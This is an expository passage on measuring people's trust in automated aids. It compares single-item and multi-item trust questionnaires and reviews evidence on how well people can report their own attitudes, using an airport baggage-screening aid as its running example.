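This may not be a disadvantage. *Comparing Single-Item and Multi-Item Trust Scales*, which is about trust in project leaders, recounts an argument from research on job satisfaction. A questionnaire about aspects of a job may leave out something that matters to an employee, or include something that doesn't. Adding up the answers then misrepresents how satisfied that person is, whereas a general question lets people weigh the aspects for themselves. A screener who never thinks about the log can ignore it when he answers a general question, but an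 average of specific questions would give his answer about the log as much weight as any other.

Whether one question or many is better depends on how the items relate to the score. In a reflective scale, the answers are effects of one underlying attitude. Someone who trusts the aid will tend to agree both that they can trust it and that they are confident in it, so either statement could largely replace the other. In a formative scale, the researcher builds the score from the items. Bergkvist and Rossiter's example is social class, calculated by adding up ratings of the prestige of people's circumstances. These items need not correlate, and leaving one out changes what the score means.

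Many trust questionnaires mix reflective and formative measures. The item "I can trust the system" is reflective. An index would be formative if it combined how well the aid finds explosives, how well it finds knives and how responsibly the airport uses its log. One general question might replace several reflective items, but researchers couldn't work out the separate parts of the index from the answer.

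The usual check on agreement between items is Cronbach's alpha, the most common estimate of internal consistency:

alpha = k ÷ (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances ÷ variance of the total score)

If the items are unrelated, the variance of the total is the sum of the item variances, and alpha is 0. If people who rate one item highly tend to rate the others highly too, the total varies more and alpha rises towards 1. When all the items have the same variance, alpha gives the same result as the Spearman–Brown formula.

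Cronbach's alpha can't be calculated for a single item, so a problem with the item can go unnoticed. Suppose a translator renders "wary" with a word that also means "careful". Screeners who like the aid may then agree with the statement because they think of themselves as careful. In a questionnaire with several items, this item's odd correlations with the others would reveal the mistake, but if it were the only question, the head of security might never find out.

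Alpha is a poor guide to coverage, though. The items "I trust the aid", "I have trust in the aid" and "The aid has my trust" might correlate at 0.95, which gives an alpha of 0.98. Items about explosives, knives and false alarms might correlate at only 0.30, for an alpha of 0.56. If each of the six items correlated at 0.40 with how often screeners follow the aid's advice, the average of the three near-copies would correlate with that behaviour at 0.41, and the average of the three varied items at 0.55. A researcher who dropped the varied items because of their low alpha would have a worse predictor.

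A long list of items can also hide a bad one. Drolet and Morrison put "unfamiliar/familiar" among items about how much people liked an advertisement. The longer the list, the more closely answers to this item resembled answers to the others. The gap between answers to it and to the first item was about 20% smaller in a list of five than in a pair, and 38% smaller in a list of ten. The last of the Jian scale's twelve items is also about familiarity.

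*Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness* recommends using an overall score for its eight items, and the separate answers when a researcher wants to know about a particular quality. The separate answers may well show which qualities to examine further, but each is a single-item measure and needs the same caution as any other.

### A direct question is not an average item

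The Spearman–Brown figures above are based on the assumption that all items are equally good. But "I can trust the system" is directly about trust, unlike most of the other statements in the Jian scale, so it should be better than the average item.

McGrath and colleagues tested the Jian scale on descriptions of AI systems, and their results suggest that answers to "I can trust the system" closely track answers to the rest of the scale. They correlated each item with the score on the remaining items, separately for three AI applications in each of two studies. For the trust item, the correlations ranged from 0.84 to 0.91.

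These figures give an estimate of the item's reliability. If the item and the rest of the scale measure exactly the same thing, the only reason they do not correlate perfectly is error, so:

reliability of the item = (its correlation with the rest)² ÷ reliability of the rest

McGrath and colleagues found an alpha of 0.94 for the whole scale. If we also use 0.94 as the combined reliability of the remaining items, a single item's estimated reliability is between 0.75 (0.84² ÷ 0.94) and 0.88 (0.91² ÷ 0.94), compared with 0.55 for the average item in the earlier example.

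These are minimum estimates, because an item's true reliability is higher if it measures something slightly different from the rest. The minimum can be far below the true value, as with the familiarity item. It correlated with the rest at only 0.33 to 0.39, which gives a reliability between 0.12 and 0.16. The estimate is this low because the item measures something other than trust, and surely not because people answer almost at random when asked what they are familiar with.

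However, the estimates are minimums only if the item's errors are independent of the other items' errors. People answered all twelve items in one sitting and on the same 1-to-7 scale, so the items probably shared some errors, which would make the estimates too high.

Mixing good and bad systems also raises the reliability estimates, just as it strengthened the correlation between trust and distrust scores. The published averages and standard deviations imply that 37% to 60% of the variance in trust came from the difference between the descriptions. If an item has a reliability of 0.80 in the mixed sample and half the variance comes from the descriptions, its reliability among people who read the same description is 0.60. The lower figure is more realistic for an airport with one aid.

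### Three items against twelve

McGrath and colleagues then shortened the Jian scale to its three strongest items, the statements about confidence, reliability and being able to trust the system, and replaced "the system" with "the AI assistant". They tested this version in two studies with 182 and 180 people, who read about an assistant that helps customers choose a phone plan. In one study the assistant had given good or bad advice, and in the other it had been honest or had favoured companies that paid. Each person answered either the three items or all twelve.

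In the table below, the effect size is the difference in average trust between the good and bad assistants, divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

| | Twelve items | Three items |
|---|---|---|
| Effect size, good or bad advice | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Effect size, honest or dishonest | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Variance in intentions explained, advice study | 80% | 85% |
| Variance in intentions explained, honesty study | 76% | 88% |

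The short version looks at least as good as the long one, though the last two rows are for a statistical model that also included people's age, education, gender, propensity to trust and the description they had read. Beyond what those predicted, the trust score added 23 percentage points with three items and 27 with twelve in the advice study, and 37 with three and 19 with twelve in the honesty study, so neither version was consistently better. Only about 90 people answered each version in each study, and the difference between effect sizes of 2.1 and 1.6 could easily be chance.

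The results also come from an easy test, because the descriptions were short and the contrast between them was stark. A screener's aid is right about some bags and wrong about others, and a small change in its error rate would be much harder to detect. The studies also measured whether people intended to follow the assistant's advice, not whether they did. "I can trust the AI assistant" and "I would follow the system's recommendation" are similar enough that people who agree with one will usually agree with the other.

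The three items are nearly the same question in three wordings. Their alpha was 0.97 in both studies, which implies an average correlation between them of about 0.92. If their errors were independent, each item alone would have had a reliability of about 0.92, only 0.05 less than all three together. Reducing random error would therefore be a weak reason to use three such items instead of one.

None of the three items in the short version is about integrity, because the integrity items did not do well enough in the item analysis. People still gave the dishonest assistant much lower scores, so the short version can detect a loss of trust caused by dishonesty, though it can't identify dishonesty as the cause.

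Averages from the two versions are not directly comparable. The assistant that gave bad advice averaged 3.45 on the twelve-item version and 2.66 on the three-item version. An airport that switched to the short version could see its average trust score fall by about 0.8 points even if nobody had changed their mind.

### The wider dispute over single items

Researchers who study jobs and advertising have argued about single items for decades. In 1997, Wanous and colleagues combined 17 studies in which 7,682 people had rated their overall job satisfaction both with one item and with a longer scale. The average correlation between the two was 0.63, or 0.67 after correction for error in the scale. They used the same kind of formula as above to estimate the minimum reliability of the single item, and got values from 0.45 (0.67 squared) to 0.69, depending on their assumptions. These estimates are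 lower than those for "I can trust the system", perhaps partly because that item was part of the scale it was compared with.

*A caveat on using single-item versus multiple-item scales* applies the approach of Wanous and colleagues to belief in a just world. It gives qualified support to single items for measuring homogeneous constructs, but holds that more complex constructs still need several items.

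Bergkvist and Rossiter argue that one item is enough when everyone easily understands the object and the quality being rated in the same way. To test this, they showed 92 business students advertisements for unfamiliar brands of painkillers, coffee, pension plans and jeans. The students rated each advertisement on three pairs of adjectives, such as good/bad, and also rated the brand. The three-item score for the advertisement correlated with a single rating of the brand at 0.75, 0.77, 0.68 and 0.68, respectively. The good/bad item alone correlated with it at 0.72, 0.75, 0.66 and 0.67. None of the differences was significant.

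The single item was slightly worse every time, though, and only 55 to 86 people rated each product. Their test also assumed that the two correlations came from separate groups of people, but the same students had provided both. Diamantopoulos and colleagues (2012) repeated the experiment with 520 students and a test that allowed for this overlap. For three of the four products, each item about the advertisement, used alone, was significantly worse than the full scale at predicting attitudes to the brand. For the fourth, pain relievers, one item matched the scale. In their other studies, an item that did well for one brand of car often did badly for another, so a researcher could not have known in advance which to choose.

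They also simulated 181,758 sets of data. The longer scale predicted significantly better in 60% of them, the single item in 14%, and neither in the other 26%. These percentages depend on the mix of conditions simulated, so they aren't the odds for any particular study. Single items did relatively well when the items in the scale correlated above 0.80, when alpha was above 0.90, when the relationship being studied was weak, or when there were fewer than about 50 people. The last two conditions aren't good reasons to choose a single item, though, because a small study of a weak relationship often can't detect a difference between two measures.

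*Measure Twice and Cut Once* makes a different objection to Bergkvist and Rossiter's experiment. The students rated the advertisements and the brands in the same survey, and predicting one answer from another given a few minutes earlier is much easier than predicting what people will do. The same objection applies to the three-item version of the Jian scale.

The best recent case for single items comes from organisational psychology. In *Normalizing the Use of Single-Item Measures*, Matthews, Pineault and Hong (2022) wrote and tested items for 91 constructs, such as commitment to an employer. They checked whether each item matched the definition of its construct, whether people understood it, whether answers were stable over a day, two weeks and a month, and whether it correlated with other measures as expected. They judged that 75 of the 91 had very good or extensive validity. Spector says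 he was sceptical at first but the results convinced him.

The obvious way to check a single item's reliability is to ask people the same question twice, though real changes of mind also lower the correlation between their answers. The items differed a great deal in reliability. For "I felt emotionally attached to my organization", the correlation was 0.73 after a day, 0.78 after two weeks and 0.69 after a month. For an item about abusive supervisors, it was 0.47, 0.59 and 0.54 over the same intervals.

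Matthews and colleagues also asked experts how broad each construct was, and found no relationship between breadth and how well the single item performed. This goes against the common advice to use single items only for narrow constructs. However, they left out constructs that researchers define inconsistently. Trust in automation has several competing definitions, so their success rate may not apply to it.

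Their way of writing items may be more useful to the head of security than their success rate. Each item either restated the definition of the construct or gave examples of it. An item written this way for trust in the baggage aid might ask, "When a missed bomb could get onto a plane, how far could you count on the aid to find it?" This includes both the risk and the job the aid is meant to do. Screeners are more likely to agree on what the question means than on what "trust" means, which also partly meets Bergkvist and Rossiter's condition. But the question no longer covers knives or false alarms.

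### Direct tests of single trust questions

Researchers have compared single trust questions with longer measures only a few times. Lee and Moray (1992) used a simulated pasteurization plant and asked one question each about predictability, dependability, faith and trust. According to Kohn and colleagues, the answers about predictability and dependability mirrored those about trust. Perhaps for this reason, many later researchers kept only the trust item. A single item is reasonable for tracking overall trust through a session, but riskier for explaining why trust changed, because two beliefs that change together in one plant may change independently in another.

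*Sensitivity of Trust Scales in the Face of Errors* (2022) compared a single item with two validated questionnaires, one of them Malle and Ullman's, in a scenario where a robot helped with COVID-19 triage (deciding how urgently patients need care). All three measures were about equally sensitive to changes in trust, but the conclusion about the single item applies to scenarios with "distinct breaks in trust". Almost any sensible question will show that people trust a robot less after it makes an obvious mistake, so the result provides little evidence about whether a single item can detect gradual changes.

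Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in automated vehicles*, recommend using one-item trust measures only when there is no alternative, and following up with further studies. This may be too strict for a survey that only needs a group average, but it is sound advice for anyone basing a large claim on one question. Kohn and colleagues are somewhat more permissive, advising researchers who need a quick measure to take an item from an established scale and cite it, so that readers at least know where the question came from and what evidence there is for it.

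A short scale is often a reasonable compromise. Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026) developed a questionnaire about health advice from AI, along with a four-item version, in *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*. Four items still fit on a phone screen, and they can cover more than a single item can if they are different statements rather than four versions of the same one.

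### Asking repeatedly

The case for a single question is stronger when trust changes quickly. On a two-hour shift, a screener might lose trust in the aid after a run of false alarms and regain it when the aid finds a knife. To track these changes, the head of security might want a rating every fifteen minutes. The screener would then answer eight questions with a single-question measure and 96 with the 12-item Jian scale, which would mean spending much of the shift filling in forms instead of looking at bags.

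Interruptions can change what a researcher is trying to measure. Kohn and colleagues note that stopping people to ask questions can make them perform worse, and that waiting until the end makes the answers depend on memory. Researchers usually give the Jian scale at the end of a task or a block of trials, but they can use very short measures to record trust dozens of times per block.

Muir and Moray (1996) asked people for a single rating of trust on a 100-point scale and then asked how confident they were in that rating. Many later researchers dropped the confidence question. It might be worth keeping at an airport, because an unsure 50 from a new screener means something different from a confident 50 from a screener with six months' experience.

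Desai (2012) made the task even simpler by asking people only whether their trust had gone up, stayed the same or gone down since their last report. Some versions let them respond whenever they notice a change, which would suit a screener who is watching a screen. But the reports can't be added up to give a level of trust. A screener who reports one rise and two falls may still trust the system more than when he started, if the rise was large and the falls were small. He may also forget to report a change. An ordinary rating at the beginning and end of the session would help to anchor the reports.

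Yang and colleagues (2017) proposed summarising repeated trust ratings by plotting them against time and measuring the area under the curve. Dividing that area by the length of the session gives an average weighted by how long trust stayed at each level.

Suppose two screeners rate the aid at the start of an hour and then every fifteen minutes. The first gives it a 6 every time. The second gives 6, 2, 3, 5 and 6, because the aid wrongly framed several bags early on. A survey at the end of the hour would give both of them a 6. If the researcher joins the ratings with straight lines, the area divided by the time is 6 for the first screener and 4 for the second:

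(6 ÷ 2 + 2 + 3 + 5 + 6 ÷ 2) ÷ 4 = 4

The area still doesn't show the order of events. Ratings that rise steadily from 2 to 6 give the same area as ratings that fall steadily from 6 to 2. She would want to see the curves themselves and compare them with what the aid was doing at the time.

Averaging repeated ratings also reduces the random error of a single question. If a screener's trust is steady and one rating has a reliability of 0.55, the average of five ratings has a reliability of 0.86 by the Spearman–Brown formula. This works only if the errors in the ratings are independent. A screener who misunderstands the question will probably misunderstand it the same way all five times. Averaging also makes less sense the more the screener's trust actually changes between ratings.

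If each rating has a typical error of 1 point, the difference between two ratings has a typical error of about 1.4 points, so one person's fall from 6 to 4 could be chance. If twenty screeners' ratings all fall by two points after the same false alarm, the change is almost certainly real.

Long questionnaires are still practical when measurements are days apart. Walker and colleagues describe a study by Beggiato and others in which 15 drivers made ten trips over two months in a car that automatically kept its distance from the vehicle in front. Trust, measured with the Jian scale, rose steeply after the first trip and levelled off after the fifth. The researchers could see this trend without asking a single question during each drive, though such a question would have added detail about particular bends or traffic jams.

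### Choosing by purpose

The head of security mostly wants the monthly survey to show whether average trust is changing. One direct question would usually be enough for that, provided she keeps the wording the same and does not use the answers to judge individual screeners. She could give the full questionnaire twice a year and after any major update. In those months she should ask the single question first, so that the twelve statements do not influence the answer.

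If the two measures disagree, she learns something she couldn't have learned from either alone. For example, if the single rating stays level while the ratings for deception and suspicion rise, she can ask screeners what has been worrying them before it affects how they work.

| Purpose | What to use | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the average trust of a group from month to month | One direct question from an established scale | A change of wording or form can look like a change in trust |
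| Follow trust within a shift or an experiment | One rating at fixed times, or reports of up, same or down | Interruptions; large errors in any one person's ratings |
| Compare individual people | A full validated scale, preferably on more than one occasion | A difference of a point may still be error |
| Relate trust to something else in a modest sample | At least three different items | More items help less than more people once there are several |
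| Include trust in a long survey about other things | The three-item version of the Jian scale, or one item if space is very short | The three items are near-synonyms and do not cover integrity |
| Find out why trust is low | Separate questions about each likely cause | Averaging them hides the cause; each answer has the error of a single item |
| Measure trust in a new language or with an unfamiliar group | A full scale, after asking a few people what the items mean to them | A mistranslated single question may go unnoticed |
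| Compare results with published studies | The same scale those studies used, unaltered | Averages from short and full versions are not interchangeable |

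## What people can and cannot report about their own trust

In April, Tom's answer to the single trust question falls from 5 to 3. When the head of security asks him why, he says at once that the aid has been giving too many false alarms. But according to the records, his lane had no more false alarms than in March. The main change in April was a new roster, which has him working beside a colleague who complains about the aid all day.

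People who say that trust is hard to report may mean any of four things:

- Tom doesn't know what made his trust fall.
- He has reactions to the aid that he hasn't noticed.
- He had no settled opinion until someone asked him for one.
- He has an opinion, but it has many sides and he can't turn it into one number.

Tom might also know exactly how far he trusts the aid but prefer not to say, which is a problem of frankness rather than self-knowledge. Researchers often treat evidence of one of these problems as evidence of another, and a remedy for one can make another worse.

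### Not knowing the cause

The best-known evidence comes from Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). Posing as consumer researchers, they asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair furthest to the right almost four times as often as the pair furthest to the left. Nobody mentioned position when the interviewers asked for reasons, and almost everyone said no when asked directly whether it had made a difference.

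Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain a judgement by choosing something that seems likely to have caused it, rather than by looking inward and finding the cause. Quality is a more believable reason for choosing stockings than their place on the table. People will still be right when the real cause is obvious and believable, but then a stranger could have guessed it too. In another of their experiments, students read a harrowing scene from a novel, and some copies included a description of a baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to how moving students found the scene, yet 86% of those who had read it said it had made the scene more moving. Students whose copies left it out gave similar answers when asked to predict its effect.

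A third experiment found that people can get cause and effect backwards when they explain a dislike, which is a concern for anyone who writes trust questionnaires. Students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent. He was warm in one version and cold in the other, but his looks, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same. Most students who saw the warm version found all three attractive, and most who saw the cold version found them irritating. The second group said these features had made them dislike him, when their dislike of him had made the features irritating. Tom may have made the same mistake. If his colleague's complaints put him off the aid, each false alarm would bother him more, and he would then name false alarms as the cause.

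Nisbett and Wilson admit they looked for situations in which people would be wrong, although their own predictions were no better than their participants' reports. They also accept that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that the experiments can't show that people are never right about causes.

In a 1978 reply, Smith and Miller objected that no evidence could refute the theory, because its defenders could always put a correct report of a cause down to a lucky guess. They also reanalysed an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows and found clear evidence that its participants had access to their own mental processes. They thought researchers should ask when people have such access rather than whether they have it.

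Smith and Miller proposed another explanation for the stocking experiment, which Newell and Shanks (2014) develop in *Unconscious influences on decision making*. The shoppers looked at the pairs from left to right, and each may have preferred the current pair as long as it was no worse than the one before. Because the stockings were identical, this rule would lead her to choose the last pair on the right, and she would be telling the truth when she said she was judging quality. Newell and Shanks compare her to someone who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one, a choice nobody would attribute to an unconscious liking for Thursdays. But nobody asked the shoppers whether they had used such a rule, so this explanation is also a plausible guess about what they were thinking.

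In a commentary published alongside Newell and Shanks's paper, a philosopher adds that people choosing between identical stockings have no good reason to report, so any reason they give will be wrong. We can learn little from this about cases where people do have a reason. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the experiment tested whether people know what caused their decision, whereas introspection concerns the process of deciding.

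The psychologists Ericsson and Simon defended verbal reports, arguing that people can say what is passing through their minds while they work but are less dependable when they explain it afterwards. *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend* treats their disagreement with Nisbett and Wilson as typical of how polarised views on introspection have become, and quotes Ericsson and Simon calling verbal reports "a rich source of data". The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests, since most of Nisbett and Wilson's evidence comes from asking people about causes afterwards.

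Newell and Shanks list four requirements for a fair test of what people are aware of. The question must be free of outside pressures, concern what really drove the behaviour, come soon enough that people haven't forgotten, and give them the same cues they had at the time. "Why has your trust fallen this month?" fails at least the last two, because Tom is in an office weeks later with no X-ray image in front of him.

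So Tom's explanation is a hypothesis, perhaps a good one, that the head of security can check against records. His answer of 3 is much less open to doubt, because nothing in the experiment suggests that the shoppers were wrong about which pair they preferred, even though they may have been wrong about why.

### Reactions that people have not noticed

It would be more serious if Tom's 3 left out feelings he had about the aid. In 1995, Greenwald and Banaji defined implicit attitudes as "introspectively unidentified (or inaccurately identified) traces of past experience", a definition that *Are questionable research practices considered a successful career strategy* still uses. Taken literally, this means that a person fails to identify the trace. A screener could know that he flinches whenever a red frame appears but not know that the habit began with a faulty machine at his last job. But many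 researchers have taken the definition to mean that people are unaware of the attitude itself.

Some old experiments seem to show attitudes changing without people noticing. In one that Nisbett and Wilson review, people who were afraid of snakes looked at slides of snakes while listening to what they believed was their own heartbeat, which stayed calm. Afterwards they went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who knew the sounds weren't heartbeats, but they did not report being any less afraid. Nisbett and Wilson found the same pattern in most studies of this kind. Smith and Miller suspected them of trying to save a doubtful theory, which held that people approach the snake because they have concluded that they aren't very frightened of it. People may deny having concluded this because they never did.

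People can also report an attitude correctly at the time but fail to notice that it has changed. Bem and McConnell had students write essays against their own opinions, which shifts people's views if they feel they wrote freely. They then asked the students what they had thought a week earlier. Students whose opinions had changed said they had thought the same then as now, while students in the control group remembered accurately. If screeners do the same, "Do you trust the aid less than you did last month?" will miss changes that two separate ratings would catch. Some experimenters ask every few minutes whether trust has gone up, gone down or stayed the same. These reports rely less on memory, but people still have to compare their current trust with their earlier trust.

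The usual evidence that implicit attitudes are unconscious is weaker than it looks. Gawronski (2019) points out that it often rests on the truism that implicit measures don't require people to be aware of the attitude being measured. People may still be fully aware of it.

Hahn and colleagues (2014) tested awareness directly by asking people to predict their results on five Implicit Association Tests, which infer attitudes from how fast people sort words and pictures. Each test compared two social groups. People predicted the pattern of their own results well. Goedderz, Rahmani Azad and Hahn, in *Awareness of Implicit Attitudes Revisited*, report that participants did so in all 17 replications, with an average within-person effect of 0.44. Hahn or people working closely with him ran all of these studies, so a replication by sceptics would be useful.

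Participants might have succeeded by knowing which groups most people favour. Rahmani Azad, Goedderz and Hahn (2022), in *Self-Awareness and Stereotypes*, checked this with tests of gender stereotypes. Shared knowledge accounted for some of the accuracy, but people's predictions about themselves were more accurate than those of randomly chosen others or the typical pattern. *Awareness of implicit attitudes reexamined* raises a harder objection: the earlier tests all used well-known targets, so people had plenty of other knowledge to go on. This matters for a baggage aid because Ines, two weeks into the job, knows far less about it than anyone knows about the social groups in those experiments.

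Knowing the pattern of one's reactions is also different from knowing how strong they are. Goedderz and Hahn (2024), in *Awareness and Calibration*, had people predict their results for pairs of foods as well as social groups. The predictions tracked the pattern about equally well for both. But people tended to call their reactions to social groups mild when they called similar reactions to foods moderate or strong. Goedderz (2023) likewise found that the people who predicted the pattern correctly underestimated and mislabelled their results.

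If trust works the same way, a screener can say with some confidence that he trusts the aid more for explosives than for knives, but it is much less certain that his rating of 5 means the same as a colleague's. The head of security can therefore rely more on differences between one person's answers than on differences between people, which is also a reason to ask about each function separately.

How much people notice about their own attitudes may depend on how the question is worded. According to *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind*, people in Hahn's experiments don't seem to have been fully aware of their attitudes until the researchers told them to pay attention to those attitudes. Hahn and Gawronski, in *Facing one's implicit biases*, found that people's stated preferences agreed better with their test results after they had predicted their reactions to pictures of minority groups. A screener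 who has never thought about his first reaction to a red frame might be able to report it if someone asks him to watch for it during the next shift.

### Having no opinion until someone asks

Ines may have no hidden attitude. If she has seen only a few dozen frames and never wondered whether she trusts the aid, the question may lead her to form an opinion from whatever comes to mind at that moment.

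Economists have found something similar with prices. *Malleability and inaccessibility of preferences* (Schilbach, 2020) describes experiments by Ariely and colleagues that showed "coherent arbitrariness". They asked people whether they would buy various goods for a sum made from the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked the most they would pay. People with higher digits offered more, but they still ranked the goods sensibly by value. A new screener's trust ratings could be just as orderly, with the aid rated higher for explosives than for knives and higher than the old aid, while their general level depended on something as minor as the previous question.

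People can also defend an opinion they never held. *People confabulate with high confidence* describes choice blindness experiments in which participants look at photos of two faces, choose the more attractive one, and then explain their choice. On some trials, the experimenter secretly hands them the photo they rejected, and they explain why they prefer it. A confident explanation from Ines is therefore weak evidence that she had an opinion before the interview.

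Asking people for reasons may even change their opinion. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 students taste and rate strawberry jams that experts had already ranked. Half of the students first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the others wrote about why they had chosen their university subject. According to the MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, the students' ratings correlated with the experts' at 0.55 if they had not analysed the jams, but at only 0.11 if they had. Wilson and Schooler suggest that people write down reasons that are easy to put into words, such as chunkiness, and then rate the jam to match.

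The article in The MIT Press Reader gives two reasons for caution about the jam study. Most students tasted all five jams before explaining anything, so they may have confused the jams. Five people in an early version explained each jam right after tasting it and agreed more closely with the experts, but five people are far too few to settle the matter. Students may also have tried to make their ratings fit their reasons because they thought the experimenters would check.

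Trust poses a further difficulty because no panel of experts can judge how far Ines ought to trust the aid the way it can rank jams. The finding that analysis changed people's ratings still applies. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) allow that a changed attitude could be better informed, although they think it is often worse. If Ines thinks hard about the aid and revises her 5 to a 3, the 3 may well be wiser, but it doesn't measure the trust she had when she went onto the lane that morning.

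### Having an opinion that will not fit into one number

Tom has worked with the aid for six months. He thinks it is good at finding bombs, bad at avoiding false alarms and middling at showing why it framed a bag. He has trouble combining these opinions into one answer.

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, argues that people are much better at picking out and recording the right information than at combining it. In one study he cites, expert doctors recorded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity of each patient's disease. The overall ratings did not predict how long patients survived, but a statistical model that combined the features the doctors had recorded did.

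Policy capturing is a method for studying how a person combines information. Researchers describe many cases, vary the details (called cues), and ask the person to judge each case. They then estimate how much weight each cue had in the judgements, usually by regression, and compare this with the weight the person says it had.

Suppose the head of security describes eight imaginary aids to Tom and asks him to rate, from 1 to 7, how far he could count on each one.

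| Bombs found | False alarms | Shows why it framed the bag | Tom's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 in 10 | Few | Yes | 6 |
| 9 in 10 | Few | No | 6 |
| 9 in 10 | Many | Yes | 4 |
| 9 in 10 | Many | No | 3 |
| 6 in 10 | Few | Yes | 5 |
| 6 in 10 | Few | No | 5 |
| 6 in 10 | Many | Yes | 2 |
| 6 in 10 | Many | No | 1 |

Because every combination appears once, she can find the weights by subtracting averages. The aids with few false alarms average 5.5 and those with many average 2.5, a difference of 3 points. The difference is 1.5 points for finding bombs (4.75 against 3.25) and 0.5 for showing reasons (4.25 against 3.75). The three differences add up to 5 points, so false alarms account for 60%, finding bombs for 30% and showing reasons for 10%. But when she asks Tom to divide 100 points according to what mattered to him, he gives 60 to finding bombs and 20 each to false alarms and showing reasons.

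In 1971, Slovic and Lichtenstein reported "serious discrepancies" between the weights people said they gave to cues and the weights inferred from their judgements. In a 1972 study described by Newell and Shanks, 13 professional stockbrokers judged shares on eight cues. Their stated weights correlated at only 0.34 with the inferred ones. People in such studies tended to exaggerate the importance of minor cues and underrate the major ones.

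The gap does not prove that Tom lacks insight. He may have told her what matters most in a baggage aid, when she wanted to know what had mattered most in his ratings. The weights also depend on the cases she chose. If the worst aids had found only 2 bombs in 10, detection would probably have counted for more. With eight ratings, changing one by 2 points changes a weight by half a point.

Invented cases also lack some of the correlations between cues that real cases have. Newell and Shanks describe a doctor who checks either a patient's weight or their blood pressure, since the two usually agree. If a researcher invents patients for whom they disagree and the doctor keeps switching between them, the regression will give each a moderate coefficient, though the doctor correctly says that both are very important.

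People do better when they only have to recognise their own weights. Harries and colleagues had doctors make prescribing decisions about 130 imaginary patients, each described by 13 cues. Ten months later, each doctor looked at 12 bar charts of weights and picked the three most like their own. Their real chart was among the three 48% of the time, against 25% by chance.

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that people know how much weight they give each attribute when they choose. Each participant made 100 choices between two homes or two films, which differed on nine attributes, and then reported how much weight they had given each one. On average, the reported weights correlated with the weights inferred from their choices at 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and at 0.57 in a study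 of films. A group of 147 decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for the homes. Many participants had used only one attribute, which is easy to report, but without them the averages were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52.

Morris and colleagues also paid observers to work out another person's weights after seeing all of that person's choices. The observers were less accurate than the people who had made the choices, so those people were probably not just inferring their weights from their own behaviour. This counts against Nisbett and Wilson's claim that self-reports contain no privileged knowledge. But unlike screeners on a busy lane, participants knew from the start that they should pay attention to how they chose. Participants' accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and those who rated themselves as insightful were no more accurate than others. Only 35% to 47% correctly reported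 the method they had used to combine the attributes, compared with 17% expected by chance.

So some screeners could probably say quite well what matters to them, but the head of security couldn't tell in advance which ones.

### Not wanting to say

A screener who thinks the survey will decide whether the airport keeps the aid may answer in whatever way gets the result he wants. Another may hide his doubts because his supervisor chose the supplier.

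*Biased by our imaginings* describes a study by Nier in which people took an Implicit Association Test on race and also answered direct questions. When they believed that the researchers could detect their true attitudes, their answers were related to their test results. At least some of what looks like ignorance of one's own attitudes may therefore be reluctance to admit them. People may also call their reactions to social groups "mild" partly because they are reluctant to admit stronger ones.

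Trust in a baggage aid is less embarrassing than racial bias, but a screener's job may depend on it. The head of security can't pretend to have a lie detector, but she can have someone outside the airport collect the answers, using code numbers if she needs to match them to the log. Asking twelve questions instead of one won't help, because a screener can distort every answer.

### Whether asking about the parts solves the problem

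People often defend long questionnaires by arguing that trust is complex and partly implicit, so no one can be expected to report it directly. On this view, researchers should ask about the parts of trust and combine the answers themselves.

The argument is good if Tom's only trouble is combining his opinions, but an average still doesn't let him decide how much each part counts. Suppose he rates the real aid 6 for finding bombs, 2 for avoiding false alarms and 4 for showing its reasons. His score is 4.0 with equal weights, 3.4 with the weights from his eight judgements, and 4.8 with the weights he stated.

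Dawes offers the best defence of using equal weights anyway. At the University of Oregon, he compared ways of predicting how highly the faculty would later rate graduate students. The admissions committee's ratings correlated with the outcome at 0.19, though he could use only 23 of the 111 students for that comparison. An equally weighted sum of test scores, grades and the selectivity of the student's college correlated at 0.48. When he estimated the weights from one part of the data and tested them on another, the correlation was 0.38. Estimated weights are unstable in small samples, and Dawes wanted at least 15 or 20 observations per predictor before relying on them.

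Equal weights work well when we know whether a higher rating on each part means more or less trust, and the parts tend to be correlated. If the three ratings correlated at 0.5 across screeners and varied equally, equally weighted scores would correlate at about 0.96 with scores that used Tom's captured weights for everyone. Even if the ratings were uncorrelated, the two sets of scores would correlate at 0.85. The head of security would rank her screeners in nearly the same order either way, but an individual score could still be far off, as Tom's three totals show.

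But Dawes was mostly predicting outcomes such as success at university or survival, whereas a trust score is supposed to describe the judge's own trust. If Tom gives false alarms too much weight, equal weights may correct his mistake and produce a better estimate of how good the aid is. They would produce a worse estimate of how much he trusts it, because he relies on his own lopsided judgement when he works in the lane.

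The example in Dawes that comes closest to trust favours the single question. He subtracted how often couples argued from how often they made love to predict each person's own overall rating of their happiness. He therefore treated the answer to one direct question as the truth and the calculated score as a rough guide to it.

The order of the questions seems to have mattered in two studies of happiness in relationships. In an Oregon study of 27 people, the number of times they made love minus the number of times they argued correlated with happiness at 0.40. In a Texas study of 28 couples, the correlation was 0.81. Dawes suggests this may be because the Texas couples rated their happiness after they had kept count. One woman decided on a divorce when she saw her totals. Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, retells the story and advises asking about the relationship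 first and the counts afterwards. The studies were small and in different places, so something else may explain the difference. Still, when a trust questionnaire ends with an overall question, a high correlation between the two may arise partly because answering the questionnaire influenced the overall answer.

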